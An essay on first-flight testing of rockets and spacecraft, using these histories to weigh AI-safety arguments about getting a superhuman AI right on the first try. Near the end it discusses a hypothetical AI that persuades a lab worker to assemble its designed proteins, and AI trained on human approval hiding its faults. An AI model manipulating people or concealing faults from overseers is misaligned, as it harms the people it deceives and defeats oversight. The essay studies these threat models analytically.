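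These rules favour calculation for aircraft that resemble ones already tested. A company might fly the first version of an airliner and then calculate the effect of a small change in its shape. Similarly, under American guidance first issued in 2003, a manufacturer can use a simulated crash to get some changes to a seat approved, after checking the simulation against real crash tests.

Replacing most flight tests of an entirely new airliner is a much more distant goal. A 2021 NASA study looked ahead to 2040. Coleman and colleagues report that some specialists at the 2025 workshop thought the industry was still very far from certification by analysis because flight tests continue to produce aerodynamic surprises.

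### Ariane 5 and the old software

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, took off on 4 June 1996 and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to a device that the older Ariane 4 had carried successfully for years.

The device, called an inertial reference system, contains motion sensors and a small computer that works out the rocket's speed and direction. Part of its software lined up the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed controllers to restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. The extra running time had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it because they didn't want to change software that worked.

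The software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The computer running the software then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. A backup computer running the same software had stopped a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer read the failed computer's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles hard to correct a turn that hadn't happened.

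The backup was meant to handle random failures, such as a snapped wire, but it was no help against a design error that both devices shared.

Engineers had several chances to find the fault on the ground. They identified seven conversions in the software that might fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, believing that those numbers could never get too large. The manufacturer then tested the device in harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, because the project's partners had agreed to leave it out of the specification. A unit test that gave the software Ariane 5's expected speeds would have been cheaper than any test of the device.

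The project also ran many simulated flights with much of the real equipment connected, but software replaced the two inertial reference systems and supplied their signals. The project had originally planned to include the real devices but dropped that plan in 1992. The Inquiry Board accepted that the technical reasons for this were valid. It thought the mistake was to assume that the device's own tests and its flights on Ariane 4 had shown it would work on Ariane 5.

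Engineers can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration on a workbench, but they could have put the device on a turntable and fed it artificial acceleration signals. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the device's software on a computer with the recorded flight path, and it failed in the same way.

### Starliner's missing half-hour

Boeing's Starliner capsule, built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, first flew on 20 December 2019, without a crew. The capsule set its mission clock from its Atlas V rocket but read the time at the wrong point in the countdown, so the clock was wrong by about eleven hours. After separating from the rocket, the capsule therefore failed to fire its engines on time to reach orbit, and instead used up propellant on small thruster firings to hold its direction precisely. Controllers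 got it into a safe orbit, but it no longer had enough propellant to reach the station, and it landed two days later.

Boeing had tested the capsule's software together with the rocket's, but ended the test at the point where the capsule separates from the rocket. The engine firing was due about half an hour after launch, and Boeing's programme manager later acknowledged that continuing the test that far would have revealed the error. The company had divided the mission into segments and tested them one at a time, because a continuous run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. If testers set the clock correctly at the start of a segment, they can't find out that the previous segment would have passed on the wrong time.

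The clock error led engineers to recheck other software while the capsule was in orbit. They found a second mistake, in the instructions for discarding the service module, the section behind the crew cabin. It could have made the module bump into the cabin after separation. Boeing sent up a correction before the landing. Its tests had missed the mistake partly because, as with Ariane 5, they used software in place of some of the real equipment.

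In 2020, a joint review by NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations, including a full test run of the mission before every flight, with as much of the real hardware as possible. Such a test would have taken about a day before the first flight. Boeing set aside $410 million for a second uncrewed flight, which reached the space station in 2022.

### Thirty engines that never fired together

The N1 was the rocket that the Soviet Union built to send people to the Moon. It flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time before its first stage had finished firing. Nobody had ever fired all 30 of that stage's engines together on the ground, according to *What can software developers learn from the Soviet Moon Landing Program?*, an essay by the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis.

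One reason was that some of the engines' valves were operated by small explosive charges, to save weight, and could not be reopened once closed. Engineers therefore fired engines one at a time, apparently only two from each batch of six. Another reason was that the stages were too big for the railway to the launch site, so workers assembled them there from pieces.

A ground firing of the whole first stage would probably have exposed the problems behind two of the failures. On the first flight, vibration broke parts loose in one engine and then ruptured a fuel line, which started a fire. The fire damaged the wiring, which led the control system to shut down every engine. On the fourth flight, the six central engines shut down on schedule after 90 seconds. The sudden stop sent a shock wave through the fuel, which burst the pipes and started another fire.

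The second failure began when a pump in one engine exploded just before lift-off. The rocket fell back and destroyed the launch pad, which took 18 months to rebuild. A component test of that engine might have revealed the fault, but the valves were single-use, so the engineers couldn't simply test an engine and then fly it.

The third failure is harder to judge. Unexpected swirls of air and exhaust at the rocket's base made it roll faster than its controls could counteract. Engineers could have measured some of the twisting force with the stage clamped down, and perhaps more with a small model in a wind tunnel. But the flow around the base changes as a rocket gains speed, so these tests might have underestimated the roll.

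NASA fired all five first-stage engines of its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, together on a test stand in 1965. The complete rocket flew successfully on its first attempt two years later.

### A heat shield that cracked in gentler heat

More complete ground tests would have revealed the faults in Ariane 5 and Starliner, and a test stand would have revealed those in the N1. But Orion, the NASA capsule that carries astronauts around the Moon, had a fault that took a flight to find.

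Orion's heat shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and slowly wears away as the capsule returns through the atmosphere. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, pieces of the charred layer broke off in more than 100 places, leaving some holes over an inch deep. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe. But neither the ground tests nor the calculations had led engineers to expect the damage.

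The capsule had returned by a *skip entry*, dipping into the atmosphere and rising out of it before its final descent, which allowed it to travel further. Engineers had tested Avcoat for this manoeuvre in arc jets, which blow extremely hot gas over a sample, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight.

The weaker heating was more harmful. Hot Avcoat gives off gas. Under strong heating, a layer of porous char forms quickly and lets the gas out. Between Orion's two dips, char formed more slowly because the heating was weaker, but the material underneath was still hot enough to produce gas. The gas could not escape, so pressure built up until the material cracked.

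Investigators worked this out from sensors inside the heat shield, about 200 samples cut from it, and 121 further ground tests. One of the best clues was that a few patches of Avcoat, which engineers had known before the flight to be porous, had not cracked. NASA's engineers reproduced the cracks on the ground after improving an arc jet and using the heating measured in flight.

A better ground test could in principle have found the problem before the flight, since the cracks later appeared in an arc jet. But the engineers would have needed a reason to test milder heating, which seems less dangerous, and a machine that could reproduce the flight closely enough. They had neither until the capsule came back. Ariane 5's engineers, by contrast, already had its planned flight path and the equipment to simulate it.

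Artemis I also had surprises unrelated to the char. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) describes unexpected melting in the bolts that hold the crew module to the service module, and 24 disturbances in the power supply, which NASA traced to radiation.

For Artemis II, NASA kept the same type of heat shield but changed the re-entry path. The capsule came in more steeply and spent less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. The flight tested the explanation, because the engineers had to rely on it before seeing the result, with four astronauts on board. The astronauts landed safely on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) reported much less damage than on Artemis I, consistent with the later arc-jet tests. According to *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), char had come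 off in about nine places.

The steeper route cut Orion's maximum travel distance after entering the atmosphere by more than 60%, so NASA has less choice of landing site in bad weather. For later missions, NASA plans to make the Avcoat more porous so that the capsule can fly the longer route again.

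## First flights and what they show

NASA sent Orion round the Moon without a crew before it put astronauts on board. It had also tested its Mercury, Gemini and Apollo capsules in flight without crews first. The Space Shuttle was the exception, carrying two astronauts on its first orbital flight, in 1981.

New airliners almost always come back from their first flight, because test pilots start gently and study the data from each flight before going a little faster or higher on the next. A rocket has to pass through its whole range of speeds and heights on its first launch, and about half of all new orbital rockets have failed at the first attempt. New companies have done worse. SpaceX lost its first three rockets, all small Falcon 1s, between 2006 and 2008. Its next design, the much bigger Falcon 9, reached orbit on its first launch in 2010, using nine engines of a type that had already flown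 on Falcon 1.

### The Shuttle before it flew

The Shuttle's orbiter took off like a rocket and landed as a glider, and people at NASA disagreed about whether its first flight should carry a crew. AmericaSpace's *'When You Got Debts'* (2021) quotes both sides. Fred Haise, an astronaut, thought an uncrewed flight would be very difficult to arrange and that a crew could work around faults. Henry Pohl, then head of engineering and development, saw no need to risk anyone and expected automatic equipment to land the orbiter better than a pilot. The Soviet Union's similar orbiter, Buran, flew to orbit and landed without a crew in 1988, so Pohl's plan was at least feasible by then.

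Shortly before leaving for the launch site, John Young, the commander of NASA's crew, insisted on repaying a colleague who had bought him lunch, because he didn't want to fly with debts.

Nobody had flown the whole vehicle, but engineers had tested much of it. In 1977 pilots released an orbiter called Enterprise from the back of a jumbo jet and glided it to the ground. Engineers fired seven full-size boosters laid on their sides, and in February 1981 they ran the main engines for 20 seconds on the launch pad. Hodges's *Shaping the Shuttle* reports that the Langley Research Center alone spent 52,900 hours on Shuttle wind-tunnel tests between 1970 and 1982, or six years of running day and night. Some designs failed in the tunnels. The earliest orbiter designs had straight wings, and the tests confirmed that the air would start to follow one wing before the other and flip the vehicle over.

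Simulation exposed other faults. Langley engineers Dick Powell and Larry Rowell built a flight simulator from an old aeroplane cockpit and an Apollo hand controller, and ran it at night, when computer time was easier to get. It revealed a rudder problem that forced NASA to redo the flight-control system.

### What the predictions missed

Young and Robert Crippen took off in the orbiter Columbia on 12 April 1981 and landed safely two days later. Many of the engineers' predictions were accurate. The rough ride on the boosters, for example, matched what the crew had felt in the simulators. But the engineers had also made several serious mistakes.

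One wrong prediction concerned the body flap, a hinged panel under the engines that helps hold the orbiter's nose at the right angle as it re-enters the atmosphere. At the highest speeds, Columbia's flap had to swing down about 16 degrees, roughly twice as far as predicted. Air that hits an orbiter at such speeds gets so hot that its molecules break apart, which changes how the pressure is spread along the belly and pushes the nose up. The wind tunnels couldn't reproduce this heating properly, and the predictions had treated the air as a simpler gas.

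Engineers also badly underestimated the pressure wave at launch. When the boosters ignite, their exhaust pushes aside the air beneath them and sends a wave up past the vehicle. The engineers had based their estimate on firings of a small-scale model, but the results didn't scale up as they expected. AmericaSpace reports that the wave buckled a strut, and that investigators later concluded the crew could have died if the strut had failed. NASA strengthened the struts and used water to weaken the wave on later launches.

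Columbia also lost 16 of its ceramic heat-shield tiles, and another 148 were damaged. The crew could see gaps on the pods beside the tail. Aviation Week's *Lessons From Space Shuttle Columbia (1981)* describes how specialists in Houston spent hours worrying over video of the gaps before deciding that the orbiter could return safely.

Columbia survived partly because its designers had allowed for errors in their predictions. The body flap could swing down more than 22 degrees, and the control system could cope with sizeable errors in the predicted forces. But the strut held by luck, since nobody had designed it for a wave as strong as the one that bent it. The crew were also lucky that the missing tiles came from a part of the orbiter that heats up much less than the nose or the belly.

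Powell counted "at least four things" that could have destroyed the vehicle on that flight. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts estimated in hindsight that the early missions had each carried about a one in ten chance of losing the crew. Testing had made success much more likely than failure, but had not made the flight safe by airline standards.

### A landing that nobody could rehearse

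NASA had even less chance to practise its landing of the Curiosity rover on Mars on 6 August 2012. The rover weighed 900 kilograms, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers. Engineers devised a sequence that ended with a manoeuvre called the *sky crane*:

1. A capsule with a heat shield enters the atmosphere and steers with small thrusters.
2. A parachute opens while the capsule is still moving faster than sound.
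3. A frame with eight rocket engines drops free, carrying the rover, and slows almost to a stop.
4. The frame lowers the rover on cables 7.5 metres long and sets it down at less than walking pace.
5. The rover cuts the cables, and the frame flies off to crash somewhere else.

A full rehearsal on Earth would not have reproduced a landing on Mars, because Earth's gravity is more than two and a half times as strong and its air is about a hundred times as dense. Engineers therefore tested the parts separately. They opened the parachute in a very large wind tunnel, carried the landing radar under a helicopter and on a fighter jet, and lowered a rover from a crane. They then simulated thousands of landings on computers, each with different winds, air densities and equipment faults.

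Curiosity came down about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of its target. The engineers didn't have to forecast the Martian air that precisely, because the capsule measured its own deceleration and corrected its course as it fell. They did not foresee that one of the rover's wind sensors would no longer work after the landing. The engines had probably thrown pebbles at it. NASA used the sky crane again successfully in 2021.

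A fair judgment of Mars landings has to include the failures. In 2016 a European lander, Schiaparelli, spun harder under its parachute than its designers had expected. A motion sensor reached the top of its range for about a second, so the computer calculated that the lander was already below ground and released the parachute almost four kilometres up. In 2014 and 2015 NASA tested a larger parachute for Mars high above the Pacific, where the air is about as thin as on Mars, and it tore both times. Curiosity's team had stayed close to a parachute design that had worked on Mars since the 1970s.

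### Starship

SpaceX has taken nearly the opposite approach with Starship, the largest rocket ever flown. It has a booster, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage, usually called the ship. SpaceX wants to catch both between two mechanical arms on the launch tower and reuse them. Before the first launch of the whole rocket, SpaceX flew five prototypes of the ship to about 10 kilometres, and only the fifth landed and stayed in one piece.

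The complete rocket has flown 15 times since April 2023. These are the flights on which SpaceX lost a stage it had hoped to bring down under control:

| Flight | Date | Lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2023 | Both stages | Leaking fuel started fires that cut off the booster's controls |
| 2 | November 2023 | Both stages | Blocked oxygen filters in the booster; a fire in the ship as it vented spare oxygen |
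| 3 | March 2024 | Both stages | Blocked filters again; clogged steering valves in the ship |
| 7 | January 2025 | Ship | Vibration broke parts of the fuel system |
| 8 | March 2025 | Ship | A hardware failure in an engine |
| 9 | May 2025 | Both stages | A burst fuel line in the booster; a failed part in the ship's fuel tank |
| 12 | May 2026 | Booster | Engines failed to restart |
| 13 | July 2026 | Booster | Too few engines ran during the landing burn |
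| 15 | November 2026 | Booster | A guidance fault sent it out to sea |

The other six flights met most of their aims. On 28 September 2026 the ship reached orbit for the first time. On the next flight it stayed up for about 22.5 hours, and the launch tower caught it on its return (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026).

Scientific American's *SpaceX's Ninth Starship Test Flight Delivers Mixed Results* describes the company's approach as "test to failure". SpaceX took some risks deliberately. On Flight 9 it brought the booster down at a steeper angle than usual to find out how much force it could take, and the booster exploded about a kilometre above the sea. On Flight 11 SpaceX left some heat-shield tiles off the ship to see whether it could survive without them, and it did. But the losses of the ships on Flights 7, 8 and 9 were unintended.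 SpaceX had planned for each ship to release dummy satellites and come down in the Indian Ocean.

### What only a flight could show

Some of these faults would have been hard to find on the ground. Wall (2025), in *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*, quotes SpaceX's finding that the vibration on Flight 7 was "several times stronger in flight than had been seen during testing". A ship clamped down for a test doesn't shake the same way as one in flight. The first launch revealed a more worrying fault, in the self-destruct charges that protect people living near the launch site. When the rocket went out of control, the charges fired, but it stayed in one piece for another 40 seconds.

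Other faults just happened to show up in flight first. On Flight 9, a diffuser failed in the ship's fuel tank, where it spreads the gas that keeps the tank under pressure. Dinner (2025) reports in *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* that engineers later reproduced the failure at a test site in Texas, and that a new version then lasted ten times its expected working life. They could have run the same test before the flight, but they didn't know which conditions to copy, which was also the problem with Orion's heat shield.

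Fixing one fault didn't always get the next flight much further. Blocked filters probably caused the loss of SpaceX's booster on Flight 2. According to Neowin's *SpaceX details Starship's feisty mid-flight explosion after FAA closed mishap investigation*, SpaceX said it had improved the filters, yet they caused trouble again on Flight 3. After Flight 7, SpaceX fired the next ship's engines for a minute on the ground and changed its fuel lines, but that ship failed at a similar point in its flight. SpaceX attributed the two losses to separate problems, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's Starship rocket loses control on its 9th launch* (2025). Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its 'Exploding Starships' Problem?* suggests they may not have been so separate, since the losses on Flights 7, 8 and 9 all involved leaks, fires or explosions in the fuel system.

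New versions also brought new failures. Flight 7 was the first with a redesigned ship, after four flights on which the old ship had reached its planned path. Flight 12 was the first with a redesigned booster, and none of the four boosters of that type has yet returned to the tower. The result of a trial flight may not hold for the next design.

The most difficult manoeuvres, however, worked at the first attempt. The tower caught a booster the first time SpaceX tried, in October 2024 (Duster, 2024, *SpaceX rocket booster successfully 'caught' on first attempt during flight test*). It also caught a ship on the first try. SpaceX had practised both over the ocean, where a mistake would destroy only a vehicle it was going to lose anyway. In that respect the catches resemble the Shuttle's first flight more than Starship's.

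### Rockets that worked first time

Two other large American rockets made their first flights in the same period. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan put its payload on the right path in January 2024, and Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit in January 2025. New Glenn's first booster was lost on the way down, but the next one landed on a ship ten months later.

Neither company avoided failure altogether. A Vulcan upper stage exploded on a test stand in March 2023, and United Launch Alliance strengthened its steel tank before the first flight. Later that year, one of the engines Blue Origin makes for Vulcan's booster blew up in a test. On Vulcan's second flight, the nozzle fell off one of its solid-fuel boosters, but the other engines made up the difference and the rocket reached its planned orbit.

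It is hard to tell whether SpaceX saved time by flying early. Vulcan and New Glenn each took between eight and nine years from public announcement to orbit, and both were years late. Starship took ten years, counting from September 2016, when Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, presented an early design. But Starship has more than four times the thrust of New Glenn, and SpaceX intends to recover the upper stage, which neither competitor attempts. Starship could also have reached orbit sooner. From Flight 3 onwards, it often flew at close to orbital speed on a path that would bring the ship down even if its engines failed to restart. Success also depends on the goal of the flight. A customer who wanted a satellite in orbit would call New Glenn's first flight a success and Starship's fourth a failure, although Starship brought both stages down under control.

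Costs are even harder to compare, because the companies don't publish matching accounts, but the price of a single vehicle explains much of the difference in how the rockets were tested. Outside estimates put a complete early Starship at around $100 million. NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, costs over $2 billion to build, and NASA had spent more than $20 billion on the programme by the rocket's successful first flight in 2022. At that price, NASA couldn't afford to learn by losing rockets. It also had less to learn, because the rocket's main engines and boosters came from the Shuttle.

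A trial can put other people at risk. The first Starship launch threw sand and rock for miles, and according to Payload, SpaceX needed seven months to get a licence for the second. Debris from Flight 7 fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airline pilots saw it burning in the sky. Vogell and Philip (2026) report in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* that SpaceX used tourists' videos to help track the falling debris after one of its 2025 explosions.

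### One attempt, or no experiments?

The first Starship launch, which ended in an explosion, set off an online argument about problems that people must solve on the first try. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI far more capable than people, which might kill everyone if its makers got it wrong. He took the explosion as a sign that even a very good engineering company does badly on a first try, and suggested that Musk wasn't qualified to run a company building such an AI.

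Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, replied that this didn't follow even if building a safe AI is exactly as hard as building a rocket that works on its first flight. SpaceX hadn't taken great pains to avoid a failure and didn't seem surprised by one, so the explosion showed only that avoiding failure costs more than the cheapest way of developing the rocket, perhaps at least 1% or even 10% more. The important question is how large that extra cost is. Christiano would call 10% manageable. Doubling the cost would be a problem, and multiplying it by ten would create a hard political problem, because competitors would be tempted to take the cheaper route.

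One reader, a programmer, objected that reliability may take far more money and time than that. If the chance of failure is inversely proportional to the money and time spent, cutting it from 10% to 1% takes ten times as much, and no amount brings it to zero. The programmer added that engineers routinely write extremely reliable code for familiar problems but almost never do so on the first try at a new one.

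Christiano thought proportion was a reasonable guess, but said the first Starship had been much more than 90% likely to fail, so the question was how hard it would be to bring the risk below that range. He also agreed that engineers need feedback from the world, and that even a 50% chance of success on a first launch would require experiments. He thought the argument wrongly equated having no second try after a failure with having no chance to experiment.

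The Shuttle and the sky crane show why that distinction matters. Neither team could count on a second try, and although both had spent years running experiments on models, engines, parachutes and simulators, neither had tried the complete system.

Several organisations have got a large new rocket to orbit on the first try, in about as many years as SpaceX took, so a fairly good chance of success doesn't seem to require ten times the effort. But these rockets were less ambitious, and nobody has shown that any amount of effort can make a first flight very safe. The Shuttle's engineers tried hard to get it right, and its first flight still had about a one in ten chance of failure. Those odds would be terrible for a failure that people could never recover from, and the reader's objection is much stronger there than it is for rockets.

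### How much a run of successes proves

Flying again and again is no quick way to prove that something is safe either. The same arithmetic applies as for nuclear warheads. If one flight doesn't affect the next, the highest failure rate p that n successes in a row leave plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

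p ≈ 3/n.

The Shuttle's first 24 flights, from April 1981 to January 1986, all brought their crews home. Dividing three by 24 gives an upper limit of 12.5% on the chance of disaster per flight, and the exact equation gives 11.7%. The record alone therefore couldn't rule out a disaster on one flight in nine. On the 25th flight, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its seven astronauts died.

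The rule is an approximation for large n, but the exact equation also works for short records. A single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, and the sky crane's two successes rule out only those above 78%. Some NASA managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at one in 100,000. Confirming that figure from flights alone would have taken 300,000 successes, or about 33,000 years at the Shuttle's busiest rate of nine flights a year. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

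The calculation also assumes that every flight is alike. Challenger took off on a morning about 8°C colder than any earlier launch. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its boosters, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints. The 24 earlier successes had all been at warmer temperatures, so using them to predict the outcome of this launch meant extrapolating.

A count of successes also leaves out near misses. Engineers examining recovered boosters found a scorched O-ring after the Shuttle's second flight and many more in 1985, so Aviation Week isn't quite right to describe the flaw as undetected until the Challenger accident. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. Similarly, foam had broken off the fuel tank on most flights for two decades before a piece of it fatally damaged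 Columbia's wing in 2003. In both cases, earlier flights had revealed the fault, but managers had got used to it because it hadn't yet caused a disaster.

### Faults that stay hidden

Sometimes a trial doesn't reveal the fault. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) starts from the usual way of developing technology, which is to try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. This method fails if people can't see what goes wrong, however many attempts they get.

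In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also learn to switch the messages off, so the program fails silently and customers have a worse experience even though the dashboard looks better. Wentworth, whose main concern is AI, argues that training a system on people's approval has the same effect, because it rewards both good behaviour and faults that people don't notice. This is less of a problem with rockets, since an explosion is hard to overlook. But a programme that rewarded managers for launching on time would still give them a reason to explain away a scorched O-ring.

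Wentworth's other examples don't depend on anyone hiding anything. Someone might build a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly in every test without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol, which oil companies began selling in the 1920s, did make engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test of an engine could not have shown what the exhaust would do to people. Finding that out required exposing whole populations for decades, which is what happened.

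Reasoning could also have done better than trial with leaded petrol. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. He worked this out from what lead does to the body and how many cars there would be, about half a century before governments began to remove lead from petrol.

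## How much experiment better reasoning can replace

Henderson had centuries of medical knowledge to reason from. Sokolsky's *Contra EY* is about technologies with far less past experience to draw on. The essay responds to a scenario in which an AI designs proteins on a computer, emails the designs to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the products, which then assemble into microscopic factories. Yudkowsky, who proposed the scenario, assumes that the AI could do this without years of testing. Sokolsky disagrees, and the argument comes down to three premises:

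1. New technology depends on predictions that nobody can compute.
2. Its inventors therefore have to run physical trials.
3. Trials happen at the pace of the physical world, however fast the inventor thinks.

Sokolsky concludes that even an AI vastly more capable than people would need decades, probably at least 30 years.

### Are the necessary predictions out of reach?

Nobody can forecast the thirtieth bounce of a pinball or exactly simulate 300 interacting quantum particles. But the essay's argument holds only if the predictions that inventors can't do without are also impossible. Its main support for this is NP-hardness, which concerns worst cases that a designer can often avoid. One reader suggests that an AI could build a machine from many simple proteins instead of a few complicated ones, and leave out any whose shape is hard to predict. Each part would then be easier to predict, but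 there would be more parts that might interfere with one another.

AI Impacts uses chaos to argue that some skills have a low ceiling, so even an unlimited intelligence couldn't be very good at them. It compares three games. Most children learn to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so nobody can play it better than they do. In chess, the best computer has been stronger than the best person since 1997, so human players were well below the ceiling. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, however intelligent they are.

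Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further, arguing that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. They conclude that people with AI advisers could compete with a far more intelligent AI. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts their conclusion. It argues that good rules of thumb are hard to find, and that the Swedish pattern could reflect chief executives' need for other qualities, such as charisma. It thinks the argument shows that the gap in skill may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

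Chaos doesn't mean that ambitious plans must fail, because people can choose plans that avoid the unpredictable parts or correct for them along the way. Critics of arguments from chaos point out that people reached the Moon even though chaotic systems are everywhere. But chaos still limits particular forecasts, and the Moon landing doesn't show how far useful skills could improve beyond human ability.

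Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a contest in which thousands of volunteers estimated the odds of political events. The best, called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. In an ordinary chaotic system, tripling the horizon would require far more accurate starting data. If the others began with an error a tenth as large as they could tolerate, the superforecasters would have needed one a thousandth as large. Their data was nowhere near that much better, so chaos probably wasn't what limited the others. Better reasoning may help much less over longer periods. An earlier study found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

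### Saving a test by thinking

Even if nobody can calculate how a design will behave, its makers may not need the obvious trial. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares list several alternatives in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book about superhuman AI. They accept that some experiments would still be needed. Christiano pointed out in the argument about Starship that needing experiments is different from needing a second try after a disaster.

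One alternative is a faster test that is just as reliable, such as measuring the footbridge very precisely under 5 tonnes instead of testing it under 10. A test like that helps only people who already suspect what to look for.

Another is to run many quick, unreliable tests at the same time. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority answer from 15 such tests is right about 95% of the time. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. Fifteen tests of a drug on cells in a dish could all give the same wrong answer if the drug behaves differently in a whole body.

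Experimenters can also combine tests and work out afterwards what the results mean. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is infected. A laboratory can number the samples in binary, using ten digits, and mix one pool for each digit. The first pool gets a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The infected sample's number has a 1 wherever the pool tests positive and a 0 everywhere else, so ten simultaneous tests can replace a thousand. If two samples are infected, the results combine the digits of both numbers and may not identify either sample. The laboratory then needs a more elaborate design, which takes more thought but still far fewer than a thousand tests.

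Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building machines that experiment faster, such as a bacterium that responds to radio signals from an AI. Such a bacterium would itself be a new technology, and Sokolsky could fairly ask how many trials it would take to develop. Their historical example, the Human Genome Project, is more convincing. It finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and did most of its mapping in the final two years, with better methods and equipment. However, engineers had to develop and test that equipment first.

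Finally, a designer can build something that works whichever theory is true. The engineers of a 1977 test satellite gave its clock a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock gained about 38 microseconds a day, within 1% of the prediction, and then switched it on. Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly say that GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of gravity and one that didn't. The switch let the engineers launch before everyone agreed that the correction was needed, but they still learned the answer from a trial. This approach also protects designers only against doubts they already have, so the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb couldn't have used it to prepare for a reaction they had dismissed.

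People may have run more trials in the past than they needed to. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software engineers experiment constantly because programs are easy to change, while people who build space probes spend much longer getting a design right before launch.

### What old data can settle

The most ambitious item on the list is to skip a test because earlier observations already contain the answer. This has a strict limit. Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, give the same probability to all the data D that anyone has collected. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

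P(A|D)/P(B|D) = P(D|A)/P(D|B) × P(A)/P(B).

The fraction after the equals sign is 1, so the data leave the odds unchanged. A reasoner may still prefer A because it is simpler, but further thought cannot make the data favour it. That requires a new observation for which A and B predict different results.

The history of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, shows how far people can get before they reach this limit. In 1859 astronomers realised that the long axis of Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and by 1882 they put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century. Some blamed an undiscovered planet, but nobody could find it. Others suggested that gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton had thought, but the Moon's motion ruled that out. When Einstein completed his theory in November 1915, it gave 43 arcseconds, and it had no number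 he could have adjusted to force the match.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that careful thinkers could tell the theory was right before astronomers tested it on new data. In May 1919, astronomers photographed stars close to the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun bent their light by about the predicted amount. This test came three and a half years after Einstein finished the theory, not eight years as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Eight years before the eclipse, he was still predicting half the correct bending. He had started work on the problem in 1907, so the thinking took longer than the wait for the test. A faster thinker with the same data might have saved most of the time Einstein spent on the theory.

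In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke reopened the question by publishing a rival to Einstein's theory, with an adjustable constant. Dicke later measured the Sun's shape and concluded that it was flat enough at the poles to cause three or four of Mercury's 43 arcseconds. If so, the rest fitted the rival theory better than Einstein's. Physicists couldn't resolve this by studying Mercury's orbit more closely, because the answer depended on how mass is distributed inside the Sun. In the late 1970s they timed radio signals that passed near the Sun on their way to and from two landers on Mars, and the delays matched Einstein's theory to about one part in a thousand.

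Yudkowsky had made a much bolder claim in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In it, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and be seriously considering it, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, replied that the frames contain almost no evidence for general relativity.

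By Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but a webcam can't show two apples doing so. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction moves each of them by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798, he used lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a specially built balance in a sealed case.

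The frames show that the apple accelerates downwards, but many theories explain that. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. General relativity implies that an observer in a small closed room can't distinguish the spaceship's acceleration from gravity, so even a perfect reasoner who knew the theory couldn't tell from the apple alone which explanation was true. titotal adds that the apple in the picture used for the argument came from a computer animation.

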